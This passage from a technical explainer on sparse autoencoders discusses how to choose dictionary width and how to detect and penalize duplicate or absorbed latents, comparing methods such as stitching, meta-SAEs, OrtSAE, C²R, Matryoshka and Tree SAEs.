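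They also looked for flat regions in the loss. As the L1 weight rises, the reconstruction error stays nearly constant for a while and then jumps. The L1 term also has a flat region, before it falls to zero because no latents remain active. The MMCS was high where the two regions overlapped. The overlap identified a good L1 weight more clearly than a good dictionary width.

Finally, they compared each dictionary with all the larger ones, using the smaller dictionary's directions in place of the true features in the MMCS. Correct dictionaries should agree with each other more than wrong ones do, because they all contain the same features, while wrong ones can differ in many ways. On the toy data, agreement peaked at the right width and penalty. But this reasoning depends on dictionaries going wrong independently. Two dictionaries can agree on latents that match no feature if the training objective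 favors the same composites in both.

### Why the signs became unclear on a language model

Sharkey and colleagues then trained dictionaries with up to 102,400 latents on a language model with six layers and 31 million parameters. No latents died, even in the largest dictionary. The loss had a flat region at around 32,000 latents but no clear peak. Agreement with larger dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, which is far from a match but more than random directions would give (about 0.14 for the best of 100,000 directions in this 1,024-dimensional layer).

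The region of highest agreement seemed to extend past the largest dictionary, so the right dictionary size might have been larger. Sharkey and colleagues took this as very weak evidence for more than 100,000 features. They also suspected noise, unfinished training and too little data. They had stored about 15 million activations per layer, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion in 2023.

Dead latents are also a poor guide to width because they can appear before a dictionary has run out of directions to learn. *ELROND* (2026) trained SAEs on 50,000 gradients from an image-generating diffusion model, with $k = 32$ throughout. At a width of 2,048, 27% of the latents were never active, but the number of live latents still rose from 1,497 to 9,228 as the width rose to 65,536. Each doubling of the width increased the number of live latents by between 40% and 50%, with no sign of a limit.

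### What a wider dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, questioned whether a right width exists. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning no unit can be broken into smaller ones. If some width gave a canonical dictionary, widening it should add nothing new.

To see what additional latents contribute, they developed a method called stitching, which moves latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one:

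1. For each latent in the wider dictionary, find its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the narrower one.
2. Classify the latent as novel if this similarity is 0.7 or less, and otherwise as a version of something the narrower dictionary already has.
3. Add the latent to the narrower dictionary and measure the change in reconstruction error.

A latent with new information should lower the error. A latent that repeats old information should raise it, because the reconstruction then includes the same contribution twice. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post, give the counts for two dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small:

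| Latents in the wider dictionary | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Versions of existing latents | 281 | 598 |

Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) were novel, although the post gives 35% as its general figure. Adding all the novel latents to the narrower dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure". The closest direction in the narrower dictionary, for words such as "suggest" and "note", had a similarity of only 0.35. The narrower dictionary was also noticeably worse at reconstructing text containing the phrase.

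Differences between training runs explain little of this. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. This also suggests that the low agreement in 2022 was not inherent to the method.

Repeated latents can replace their counterparts in the narrower dictionary, but they can't simply be added to it. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a similarity above the threshold, then swapped each linked group in the narrower dictionary for its counterpart in the wider one. Most swaps raised the error but lowered L0. The wider dictionary thus uses some of its latents to represent new information and others to represent old information more sparsely.

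The threshold of 0.7 that separates the two groups was somewhat arbitrary, and about a third of the latents above it still lowered the error. For two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers had to use 0.4. The exact shares therefore matter less than the finding that both groups are large. A single dictionary can split some features too finely while still lacking latents for rarer ones, as a commenter on the earlier post observed, so changing its width cannot correct both faults.

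### Breaking latents into parts

Some latents in the wider dictionaries closely resembled several latents in a narrower one, as a composite would. To test whether such latents can be broken into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It was trained to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its own 2,304 latents.

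One latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less plausibly, Californian cities. The meta-SAE's directions resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with their closest matches from an ordinary SAE and retrained its encoder, its accuracy fell only slightly. Latents in wide dictionaries therefore seem to contain the latents of narrower ones.

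The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition is partial. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the other four options were random latents, so even a loosely related list of parts would often have been enough to identify the right one. The experiment shows that many latents are not atomic as directions, but it did not test whether the network uses them as units.

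Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique, complete and atomic dictionary, and that researchers should choose a width for each task. They studied only two language models and none of the largest dictionaries. They also leave open whether canonical units exist and could be found by another method.

### Counting bits

Without a canonical width, researchers need another criterion for choosing between dictionaries. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes using description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations at a fixed accuracy. A wider dictionary can describe each activation with fewer latents, but specifying which latents are active takes more bits per latent.

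The criterion gives a clear answer to when a composite is worthwhile. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs, always with the same strength. Reporting whether something with probability $p$ has occurred takes on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Two latents, one per feature, need $2H(0.1) = 0.938$ bits per input. The alternative has three latents, one for A alone, one for B alone and a third for both together. If both features are present in a share $q$ of inputs, this costs $2H(0.1-q) + H(q)$ bits.

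| Inputs with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Adding a third latent for the combination of two features always lowers L0, but it saves bits only if the features occur together in at least about 2.5% of inputs. That is 2.5 times the chance rate and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. Minimizing description length would therefore exclude the latent that combines two uncorrelated features in the *Broken Latents* experiment.

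Both dictionaries carry the same information about A and B. Their description lengths differ because Ayonrinde and colleagues count the bits for each latent separately, as they want each latent to be understandable on its own. If A and B are correlated but have separate latents, this method counts the information they share twice.

For features that vary in strength, Ayonrinde and colleagues use $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ bits as an upper bound on the description length per token, where $D$ is the dictionary width and $B$ is the number of bits per activation value. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the 768 original activation values. For a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, the paper reports 13,993 bits, but this figure comes from multiplying the two terms in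 the bracket instead of adding them. The correct figure is about 2,006 bits, so the ordinary SAE still has the shortest description of the three.

But the bound leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. A dictionary with one latent for each of 300 million training tokens, the kind of optimum that Dorrell derived, would need only about 35 bits per token to identify the right latent and its scale, so it would look far better than the ordinary SAE. Sending its directions, however, would add 5,376 bits per token, while sending the ordinary SAE's 25,000 directions would add less than one. Description length rules out memorizing the data only if it includes the bits for the dictionary or is measured on new data.

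Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the description-length criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small spots, and very wide ones learned almost complete digits. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

Anthropic's researchers had less success with a similar idea. *Circuits Updates* (2023) defined total information as the bits needed for both the codes and the dictionary. On synthetic data, the best trade-off between total information and error came at the true number of features. The researchers wrote that a similar result on real data would be significant evidence that real features exist. A few months later, Bricken and colleagues reported that total information on a language model did not generally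 track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse the codes were. Some runs with an L0 in the hundreds had less total information than sparser runs.

Those dense runs also had lower errors, so the comparison mixed accuracy with length. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this by setting the error level first. However, they trained dictionaries only on the digits, and they calculated their GPT-2 figures for one existing dictionary. It is still unknown whether minimizing description length gives a useful width for a language model.

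### When the dictionary is too narrow

Narrow dictionaries can also mix features, so the composites in wide dictionaries are not reason enough to keep the dictionary small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a narrow dictionary has a latent for only one of two correlated features, that latent takes on part of the other. They call this hedging.

The simplest experiment uses two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single latent. Feature 1 is present in 25% of inputs. Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, in a fifth of those inputs. The latent learns feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2.

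The latent mixes the two features because mixing lowers the squared error. If the latent's direction is exactly feature 1, the average error on inputs that contain feature 1 is 0.20, because the reconstruction misses feature 2 a fifth of the time. Without an offset, the best single direction is feature 1 plus 0.24 times feature 2. This direction is slightly wrong when feature 1 occurs alone, but it reduces the average error to 0.15. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, since the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as a correct one would be.

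If feature 2 could also occur without feature 1, but less often, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing. If the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of feature 2, and a stronger penalty made no difference. In both cases, an SAE with two latents learned the correct features. Setting L0 too low causes similar mixing, but here one feature has no latent at all, so allowing more latents to be active doesn't add the missing one.

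To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues used the fact that a new latent should draw its feature out of the latents that had absorbed part of it:

1. Train an SAE, then make a copy with 64 additional latents.
2. Train both versions on the same 250 million tokens.
3. For each original latent, measure how far its decoder direction differs between the two versions, counting only the part of the difference that lies along the new latents' directions.
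4. Subtract the same measurement for 64 random directions, and average over the original latents.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this hedging degree was high at widths up to 4,096 and much lower in wider dictionaries, though still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. Part of the decline may come from the measure, because 64 new latents enlarge a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Adding them should therefore change each original latent less in the large dictionary, whether or not that latent is a blend.

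For example, the researchers added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to respond to style sheets in HTML code. The existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a style sheet.

Narrowing the dictionary increases hedging and reduces absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their nested inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. With five nested widths from 128 to 32,768, they got the best results on sparse probing and feature splitting when each dictionary had about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. Some hedging and absorption remain, because a single set of weights can't balance the two for every feature.

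### When extra latents tile a continuous feature

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging only if the new latents represent features that don't have a latent yet. They may instead divide up a feature that already has several. Bussmann and Leask found a latent for weekdays in their smallest dictionary, and separate latents for the individual days when the dictionary had 49,152. This split can stop at seven, but a continuous feature, such as an angle represented by a position on a circle, has no natural stopping point.

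A feature manifold is the curve or surface formed by all the values of a feature that needs more than one dimension. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circular feature manifold. The latents together covered the circle, each active on its own arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until the SAEs had dozens of latents.

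Tiling uses up latents that could represent other features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature, with the aim of minimizing

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency, $L_i$ is the loss on that feature and $N$ is the width. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like this, each additional latent would go to the most frequent feature still without one. On a manifold, the loss can fall gradually, in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. Another latent for a common manifold may then lower the total loss more than the first latent for a rare feature does.

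How many more features a wider dictionary finds depends on how fast the feature frequencies decline. Suppose all features are manifolds and the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. One common manifold can be enough to cause this shortfall. In a simulation where every other feature was either present or absent, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

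Michaud and colleagues also give the best reason to doubt that this happens in practice. Every point on their circle and spheres is equally far from the center, whereas real features vary in strength. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension, one for each sign.

The encoder's fixed threshold probably explains the difference. If a latent activates when the input's projection onto its direction exceeds 0.9, it covers 26 degrees on either side at distance 1 from the origin. At distance 2 it covers 63 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it never activates. No threshold gives it the same narrow arc at every distance.

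Evidence from trained dictionaries doesn't settle whether $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Michaud and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from the activation frequencies of latents in Gemma Scope, which would be well above the $\beta$ of about 0.05 they measured on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. But the frequencies they report decline with exponents of only 0.57 to 0.74. Their formula sets the exponent at $1 + \alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be negative, which is outside the range their model covers.

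Tiling should also leave many latents with almost identical directions. On a circle with 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries had a neighbor that close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 such latents, but in the one the researchers examined in more detail, those neighbors were dead. Heavy tiling of low-dimensional features therefore looks uncommon in these dictionaries, though higher-dimensional manifolds could hold many latents without such close neighbors.

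### Choosing a width for a task

Researchers can train dictionaries at several widths, for example 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536, and compare them on the task they care about. They should adjust the sparsity level separately at each width. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) instead uses the same sparsity settings at every width, so that differences in how well a model can be made to forget information come mainly from the width. However, the shared settings may suit one width better than another.

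Stitching can then show what the next larger dictionary would add. If few of its latents lower the smaller dictionary's error when added to it, the extra width mostly makes the representation sparser. If many do, the smaller dictionary is missing information, and its existing latents may be affected by feature hedging. These novel latents still need checking, because a lower error doesn't show that a latent matches a feature.

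The best width can vary even within one project. Leask and colleagues tested how well single latents could classify text in eight datasets, and the effect of width differed across datasets. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compared four widths on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The latents explained the model's predictions most faithfully at a width of 640 but matched clinically relevant measurements best at 1,280. At 2,560, both scores were lower than at 1,280, and the share of dead latents had risen from 2% to 23.5%.

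Researchers can also combine latents from several widths. Bussmann and Leask started with their 768-latent dictionary, added novel latents from successively wider ones, and retrained the decoder. The combined dictionary reconstructed activations better with about 40,000 latents than an ordinary one did with 98,304. But it left out the latents that make wide dictionaries sparse, so its L0 was much higher. A smaller version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar width.

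## How to detect duplicate features and discourage them in training

When Bussmann and Leask combined dictionaries of several widths, they identified repeated latents by direction alone, with a cutoff of 0.7. Within a single dictionary, researchers can also compare when two latents are active and how each affects the network.

### Three tests for duplicates

Comparing decoder directions requires only the SAE's weights. For each latent, a researcher finds the other latent with the most similar decoder direction. This is the calculation behind mean max cosine similarity, applied within one dictionary. The average cosine similarity over all pairs helps in choosing L0 but can't detect duplicates.

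Comparing activity requires data. The coverage of latent $b$ by latent $a$ is the share of $b$'s active inputs on which $a$ is also active:

$$\text{coverage}(a, b) = \frac{\#\{x : z_a(x) > 0 \text{ and } z_b(x) > 0\}}{\#\{x : z_b(x) > 0\}}$$

Duplicate latents cover each other, meaning that each is active on most of the inputs that activate the other. High coverage in only one direction suggests a general feature and a special case of it. For example, if a "dog" latent is active on 1,000 inputs and a "labrador" latent is active on just 50 of those, "dog" covers "labrador" completely, but "labrador" covers only 5% of "dog".

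To compare latents' effects, a researcher runs the network with each latent's direction added separately to the same activations and compares the changes in the output. An approximation that takes less compute multiplies a latent's activation by the slope of the network's prediction loss along the latent's direction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses the size of this product to rank latents by importance. The ranking doesn't identify duplicates, because unrelated latents can have equal scores. It can also undervalue duplicates, since two copies that share an activation equally each get half the score a single latent would get.

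Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, give examples of latents that are related by activity but not by direction. One of their dictionaries for GPT-2 small has a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By coverage, this latent is the parent of another that responds to "Republican" and "Democrat", because it is weakly active on those words too. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect when the political latent was active, and used the probe's direction as the direction of the political concept. The time latent's direction had little similarity to the probe's.

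The opposite error occurred with a latent for "Monday". A latent that responds to "Mon" and "Poly", apparently as prefixes for numbers, aligned better with the "Monday" probe than the time latent did. Matching by direction alone would therefore pair "Monday" with the number-prefix latent before the time latent.

Coverage is generally a poor indicator of whether two features have similar directions. Among pairs with complete coverage, Cao and colleagues measured an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.044 in one of their own SAEs and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03.

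Neither measure determines whether two latents have the same effect on the output. Suppose two latents have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. If later layers use only the first coordinate, adding either direction changes the output in the same way, by 1 unit for the first latent and 0.8 for the second. If they use only the second coordinate, only the second latent has an effect. The effect test is therefore most useful for pairs that are similar but not identical. It always gives the same result for identical directions, so it can't replace the activity test.

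### How to read a similarity threshold

The cosine similarity between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has mean zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard deviation is about 0.021, so a similarity of 0.7 is more than 33 standard deviations above the mean for random directions.

A feature's similarity to its nearest neighbor needs a higher baseline, because the nearest neighbor is the most similar of many candidates. For 65,536 random directions in this space, the average similarity to the nearest neighbor is about 0.09. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 0.33 in BatchTopK SAEs with that many features, so features in these dictionaries are much more similar to their nearest neighbors than random directions would be.

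But ruling out chance doesn't show that two latents mean the same thing. At a similarity of 0.7, 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Sharing 90% requires a similarity of 0.95. "Red" and "triangle" are perpendicular, but a "red triangle" composite has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it counts as a duplicate of both at a threshold of 0.7.

The random baseline can also be too low. If half of every direction's squared length lies along one common axis, two otherwise unrelated latents have a similarity of 0.5. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) gives less weight to directions that many latents share. It replaces the dot product $d_i^\top d_j$ with $d_i^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} d_j$, where the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions, and then normalizes the result. A threshold chosen for cosine similarity doesn't carry over to this measure.

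A threshold is easier to justify if the similarities form two separate groups, as they did when *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched latents across seeds. Otherwise, researchers can sample pairs at several similarity levels, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and check how many also pass the activity and effect tests.

### Removing duplicates from a finished dictionary

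A simple greedy procedure removes similar latents after training:

1. Put the latents in order, for example from the most to the least frequently active.
2. Keep the first latent.
3. Compare each later latent with all the latents kept so far.
4. Discard it if its highest similarity is above the threshold $\tau$. Otherwise keep it.

The procedure guarantees that no two remaining latents have a similarity above $\tau$, but the order in which it processes them determines which ones remain. For example, with "red" at $(1, 0)$, "triangle" at $(0, 1)$, their composite at $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $\tau = 0.7$, the procedure discards the composite if it comes last, but keeps it and discards both parts if it comes first. At $\tau = 0.75$, all three remain in any order. Ordering by frequency usually favors general latents, but a composite can be more frequent than a part that rarely occurs alone.

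A graph makes such chains visible. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) links every pair of latents whose similarity exceeds a threshold and computes the clustering coefficient, which is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples. Three copies of one latent form a triangle and give a coefficient of 1. In the composite example, the "red" and "triangle" latents are linked only through the composite, so the coefficient is 0. Discarding all but one latent is reasonable for the three copies but destroys information in the composite example.

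Deleting a latent also changes the reconstruction. If two exact duplicates have activations of 3 and 2, deleting the second reduces their total from 5 to 3. Adding the second's activation to the first keeps the total at 5, so the reconstruction doesn't change. Fragments can be merged into one general latent in the same way, also without changing the reconstruction. Merging two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.7 is much less accurate, because even the best multiple of the remaining direction misses 51% of the squared length of the other latent's contribution.

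Replacing duplicates during training has a precedent in signal processing. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) learns a dictionary by alternating two steps. It first finds a sparse code for every signal with the dictionary fixed. It then updates the dictionary's entries, called atoms, one at a time, fitting each atom to the errors that the other atoms leave on the signals that use it. An atom that no signal uses has no errors to fit, so K-SVD replaces atoms that are used too rarely. It also replaces one of any two atoms that are too similar. In both cases, the replacement is a signal that the dictionary represents poorly.

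The resampling procedure of Bricken and colleagues resembles K-SVD's rule for replacing rarely used atoms, but it doesn't detect similar atoms. K-SVD is slow on large dictionaries, mainly because of the atom updates. *DB-KSVD* (2025) speeds up these updates so that the method can be applied to transformer activations. Replacing similar atoms during training makes better use of the dictionary than deleting them afterward, but it has the same weakness as any method with a similarity threshold. If two real features are closer than the cutoff, one of them keeps losing its atom.

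### Penalizing similar directions: OrtSAE

OrtSAE instead adds a penalty on similar directions to the training loss. At each step, it divides the latents at random into chunks of 8,192 and finds each latent's nearest neighbor within its chunk. The penalty is the average squared similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{j \neq i,\; j \in C(i)} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

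Here $n$ is the number of latents and $C(i)$ is the chunk that contains latent $i$. Korznikov and colleagues add 0.25 times the penalty to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE. For the three latents "red", "triangle" and "red triangle", each nearest-neighbor similarity is 0.71, so the penalty is 0.5, and it drops to 0 if "red triangle" is removed.

With 65,536 latents, two duplicates land in the same chunk about one time in eight, or about 30,000 times over the roughly 244,000 training steps. Chunking makes the computation grow in proportion to the dictionary width instead of its square. The researchers also tried computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight. Training then took 361 minutes, or 340 with smaller chunks, compared with 325 for BatchTopK. But smaller chunks miss more neighbors, and increasing the number of chunks from 4 to 64 raised the average nearest-neighbor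 similarity from 0.10 to 0.20.

Penalizing the squared cosine similarity between two directions pushes them apart with a force proportional to $\sin 2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The force is strongest at 45 degrees (a similarity of 0.71), which is the angle between the composite and each of its parts. At a similarity of 0.99 the force is only 28% of the maximum, and for exact duplicates it is zero. Other parts of training can still separate such pairs, but the penalty is better suited to composites and loosely related latents than to exact duplicates.

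*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalizes the squared similarity of every pair of directions, including nearly opposite ones, which OrtSAE does not penalize. Summed over all pairs, this penalty can't come close to zero in a wide dictionary. For 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the sum is at least about 900,000, and a pair of duplicates adds only 1, so the penalty mostly controls how evenly the whole dictionary spreads out. Another variant, in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), compares one latent's encoder weights with another's decoder direction to discourage the dictionary from learning several latents for the same concept, such as "dog". This variant also greatly reduced the number of dead latents.

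Korznikov and colleagues compared OrtSAE with other designs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. At layer 12 of Gemma and an L0 of 70, OrtSAE's absorption rate was 0.17 (65%) lower than BatchTopK's. At layer 20, the rate fell from 0.220 to 0.095, while explained variance fell only from 0.843 to 0.836. Automated interpretation scores were about the same.

Some other reported gains are weaker evidence. To measure composites, the researchers trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues had done, and counted lower explained variance as an improvement. At layer 20 of Gemma, explained variance fell from 0.490 to 0.340. But random directions would also be hard to rebuild from a few shared parts, so a penalty that spreads the directions out can improve this score without improving the features. The claim of 9% more distinct features has a similar problem. In OrtSAE, 9% of latents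 had no counterpart above a similarity of 0.2 in a BatchTopK dictionary, while 1.5% of BatchTopK latents had none in OrtSAE. A latent can lack a counterpart because it represents a new feature or because the penalty moved it away from a real one.

Korznikov and colleagues decomposed a BatchTopK latent for the word "Queen" into two OrtSAE latents, one for the word and one for royal titles in general. They also decomposed a latent for "jaw" into a sum of latents for "jaw", the mouth and the letters "aw". These are selected examples, but the parts include general latents that absorption would otherwise remove.

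### Penalizing scattered activity: C²R

Jin and colleagues include activity as well as direction. For each latent, their penalty finds the nearest neighbor $j(i)$ and takes the similarity $\rho_i$, with negative values set to zero. If $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s activations across a training batch, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C²R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2\big).$$

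Penalizing the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the latents' activation vectors, each taken across inputs, discourages splitting a feature between duplicate latents. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on four inputs. If one latent represents it on all four, that latent's activation vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$. If two latents with the same direction take two inputs each, their lengths sum to $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. The L1 sum is 4 in both cases, so an ordinary L1 sparsity penalty doesn't discourage the split.

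Jin and colleagues describe this as a penalty on the joint activation of similar latents, but the formula also penalizes fragments that are never active together. If two duplicates share every activation equally, each has a list of length 1, and the sum is 2, the same as for a single latent. In that case, the only pressure to change comes from the factor $\rho_i^2$, which pushes the directions apart. This push is weaker for less active latents, which is meant to protect rare latents and those still developing.

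For absorption, Jin and colleagues prove a conditional result. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the general latent's activity that a narrower latent has taken over on the inputs they share. Let $A$ be the general latent's summed squared activity on its other inputs, and $B$ the corresponding sum for the narrower feature. Leaving out the factor $\rho_i^2$, the penalty discourages further absorption if

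$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}.$$

In a trained SAE, 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs met this condition. The median ratio $A/B$ was about 82, which puts the boundary at $\alpha \approx 0.10$. Below the boundary, the penalty encourages absorption instead of discouraging it, so for a typical pair this term alone would leave about a tenth of the activity absorbed.

Penalizing only nearest neighbors was essential. Applying the penalty to all pairs raised average nearest-neighbor similarity to 0.57. Removing the similarity factor lowered the score for how well reconstructions preserve the network's predictions from 0.963 to 0.844. The method uses OrtSAE's chunks and five-step interval, and the researchers report that it adds slightly more training time than OrtSAE does.

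### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs leave similarity alone and change what the dictionary must reconstruct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used nested dictionaries with 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The loss adds up their squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

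Here $M$ is the set of nested widths, and the last term is the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

The earlier example of perpendicular parent and child features shows the effect on absorption. Suppose the parent latent is in the smallest dictionary and the child latent is only in a larger one. On an input with both features, a correct parent latent leaves the smallest dictionary with an error of 1 because the child is missing. If the child latent absorbs the parent's role, the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither feature, and its error is 2. Absorption therefore adds an error of 1, far more than the saving of about 0.06 found earlier with a penalty weight of 0.1.

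This protection works only between nested levels. Two latents that enter at the same level can still duplicate or absorb each other, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that redundancy remains within levels.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, instead of the three BatchTopK needed. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once a latent for that name appeared. The Matryoshka SAE kept both the general latent and the latents for individual names.

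Explained variance fell from 72% to 70%. Bussmann and colleagues reported that training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer, while Korznikov and colleagues measured an increase of only 15%. The larger drawback may be the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found in the narrow inner dictionaries.

Jin and colleagues trained all these designs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of about 100. The similarity and absorption figures are averages over five seeds. The last column measures how well setting a few latents to zero removes a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions.

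| Design | Nearest-neighbor similarity | Absorption rate | Dead latents | Cue removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.06% | 0.035 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 4.61% | 0.086 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.90% | 0.105 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.10% | 0.117 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and the best cue removal, even though their directions were more similar to each other than in OrtSAE or C²R. Low similarity is therefore a poor substitute for measuring absorption directly. The difference in absorption between OrtSAE and C²R is within the uncertainty across seeds. The number of latents per first letter ranged only from 1.04 to 1.10 across the four designs, so the evidence that C²R reduces splitting is weak.

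### An explicit hierarchy

A Matryoshka SAE has general and specific latents but no record of which belong together. Tree SAE assigns each latent a parent, either another latent or an always-active root. A latent can be active only if its parent is:

$$z_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} z_i(x) & \text{if } z_{\text{parent}(i)}^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The loss again sums the errors of successively larger parts of the dictionary. The gate forces the kind of nesting that Dorrell showed an optimal L1 dictionary cannot contain. Because the gate gives every child complete coverage by design, coverage is useless as evidence for a pair. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both the parent's and the child's directions to align with a probe for the child's concept.

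A fixed tree would leave latents stuck under inactive parents, so the method moves dead children during training. It measures each parent's accumulated loss and assigns children one at a time to the parent with the most loss per child. With losses of 12, 6 and 2 and four children to place, the parents get three, one and none. In a test with four levels, this cut the share of dead latents at the third level from 8% to almost zero. Cao and colleagues still list a high number of dead latents as a limitation, and they detach the remaining dead latents from their parents halfway through training.

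On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs scored about the same as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting but reconstructed activations better. They also contained many more parent-child pairs that passed both the coverage and the probe test. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, which means few of them were duplicates. But some assigned pairs failed the probe test, and these results come from a much smaller model than Gemma 2 2B.

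### When real features lie close together

A penalty on similarity can damage a correct dictionary, because the network itself may represent two related features with similar directions. Suppose two real features have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ and never occur together. A correct dictionary has a latent for each and activates one at a time. If a strong penalty makes the latents perpendicular, their directions could become $(0.89, -0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$. Each feature then activates both latents, one at 0.89 and the other at 0.45. The reconstruction is still exact, but neither latent represents a single feature.

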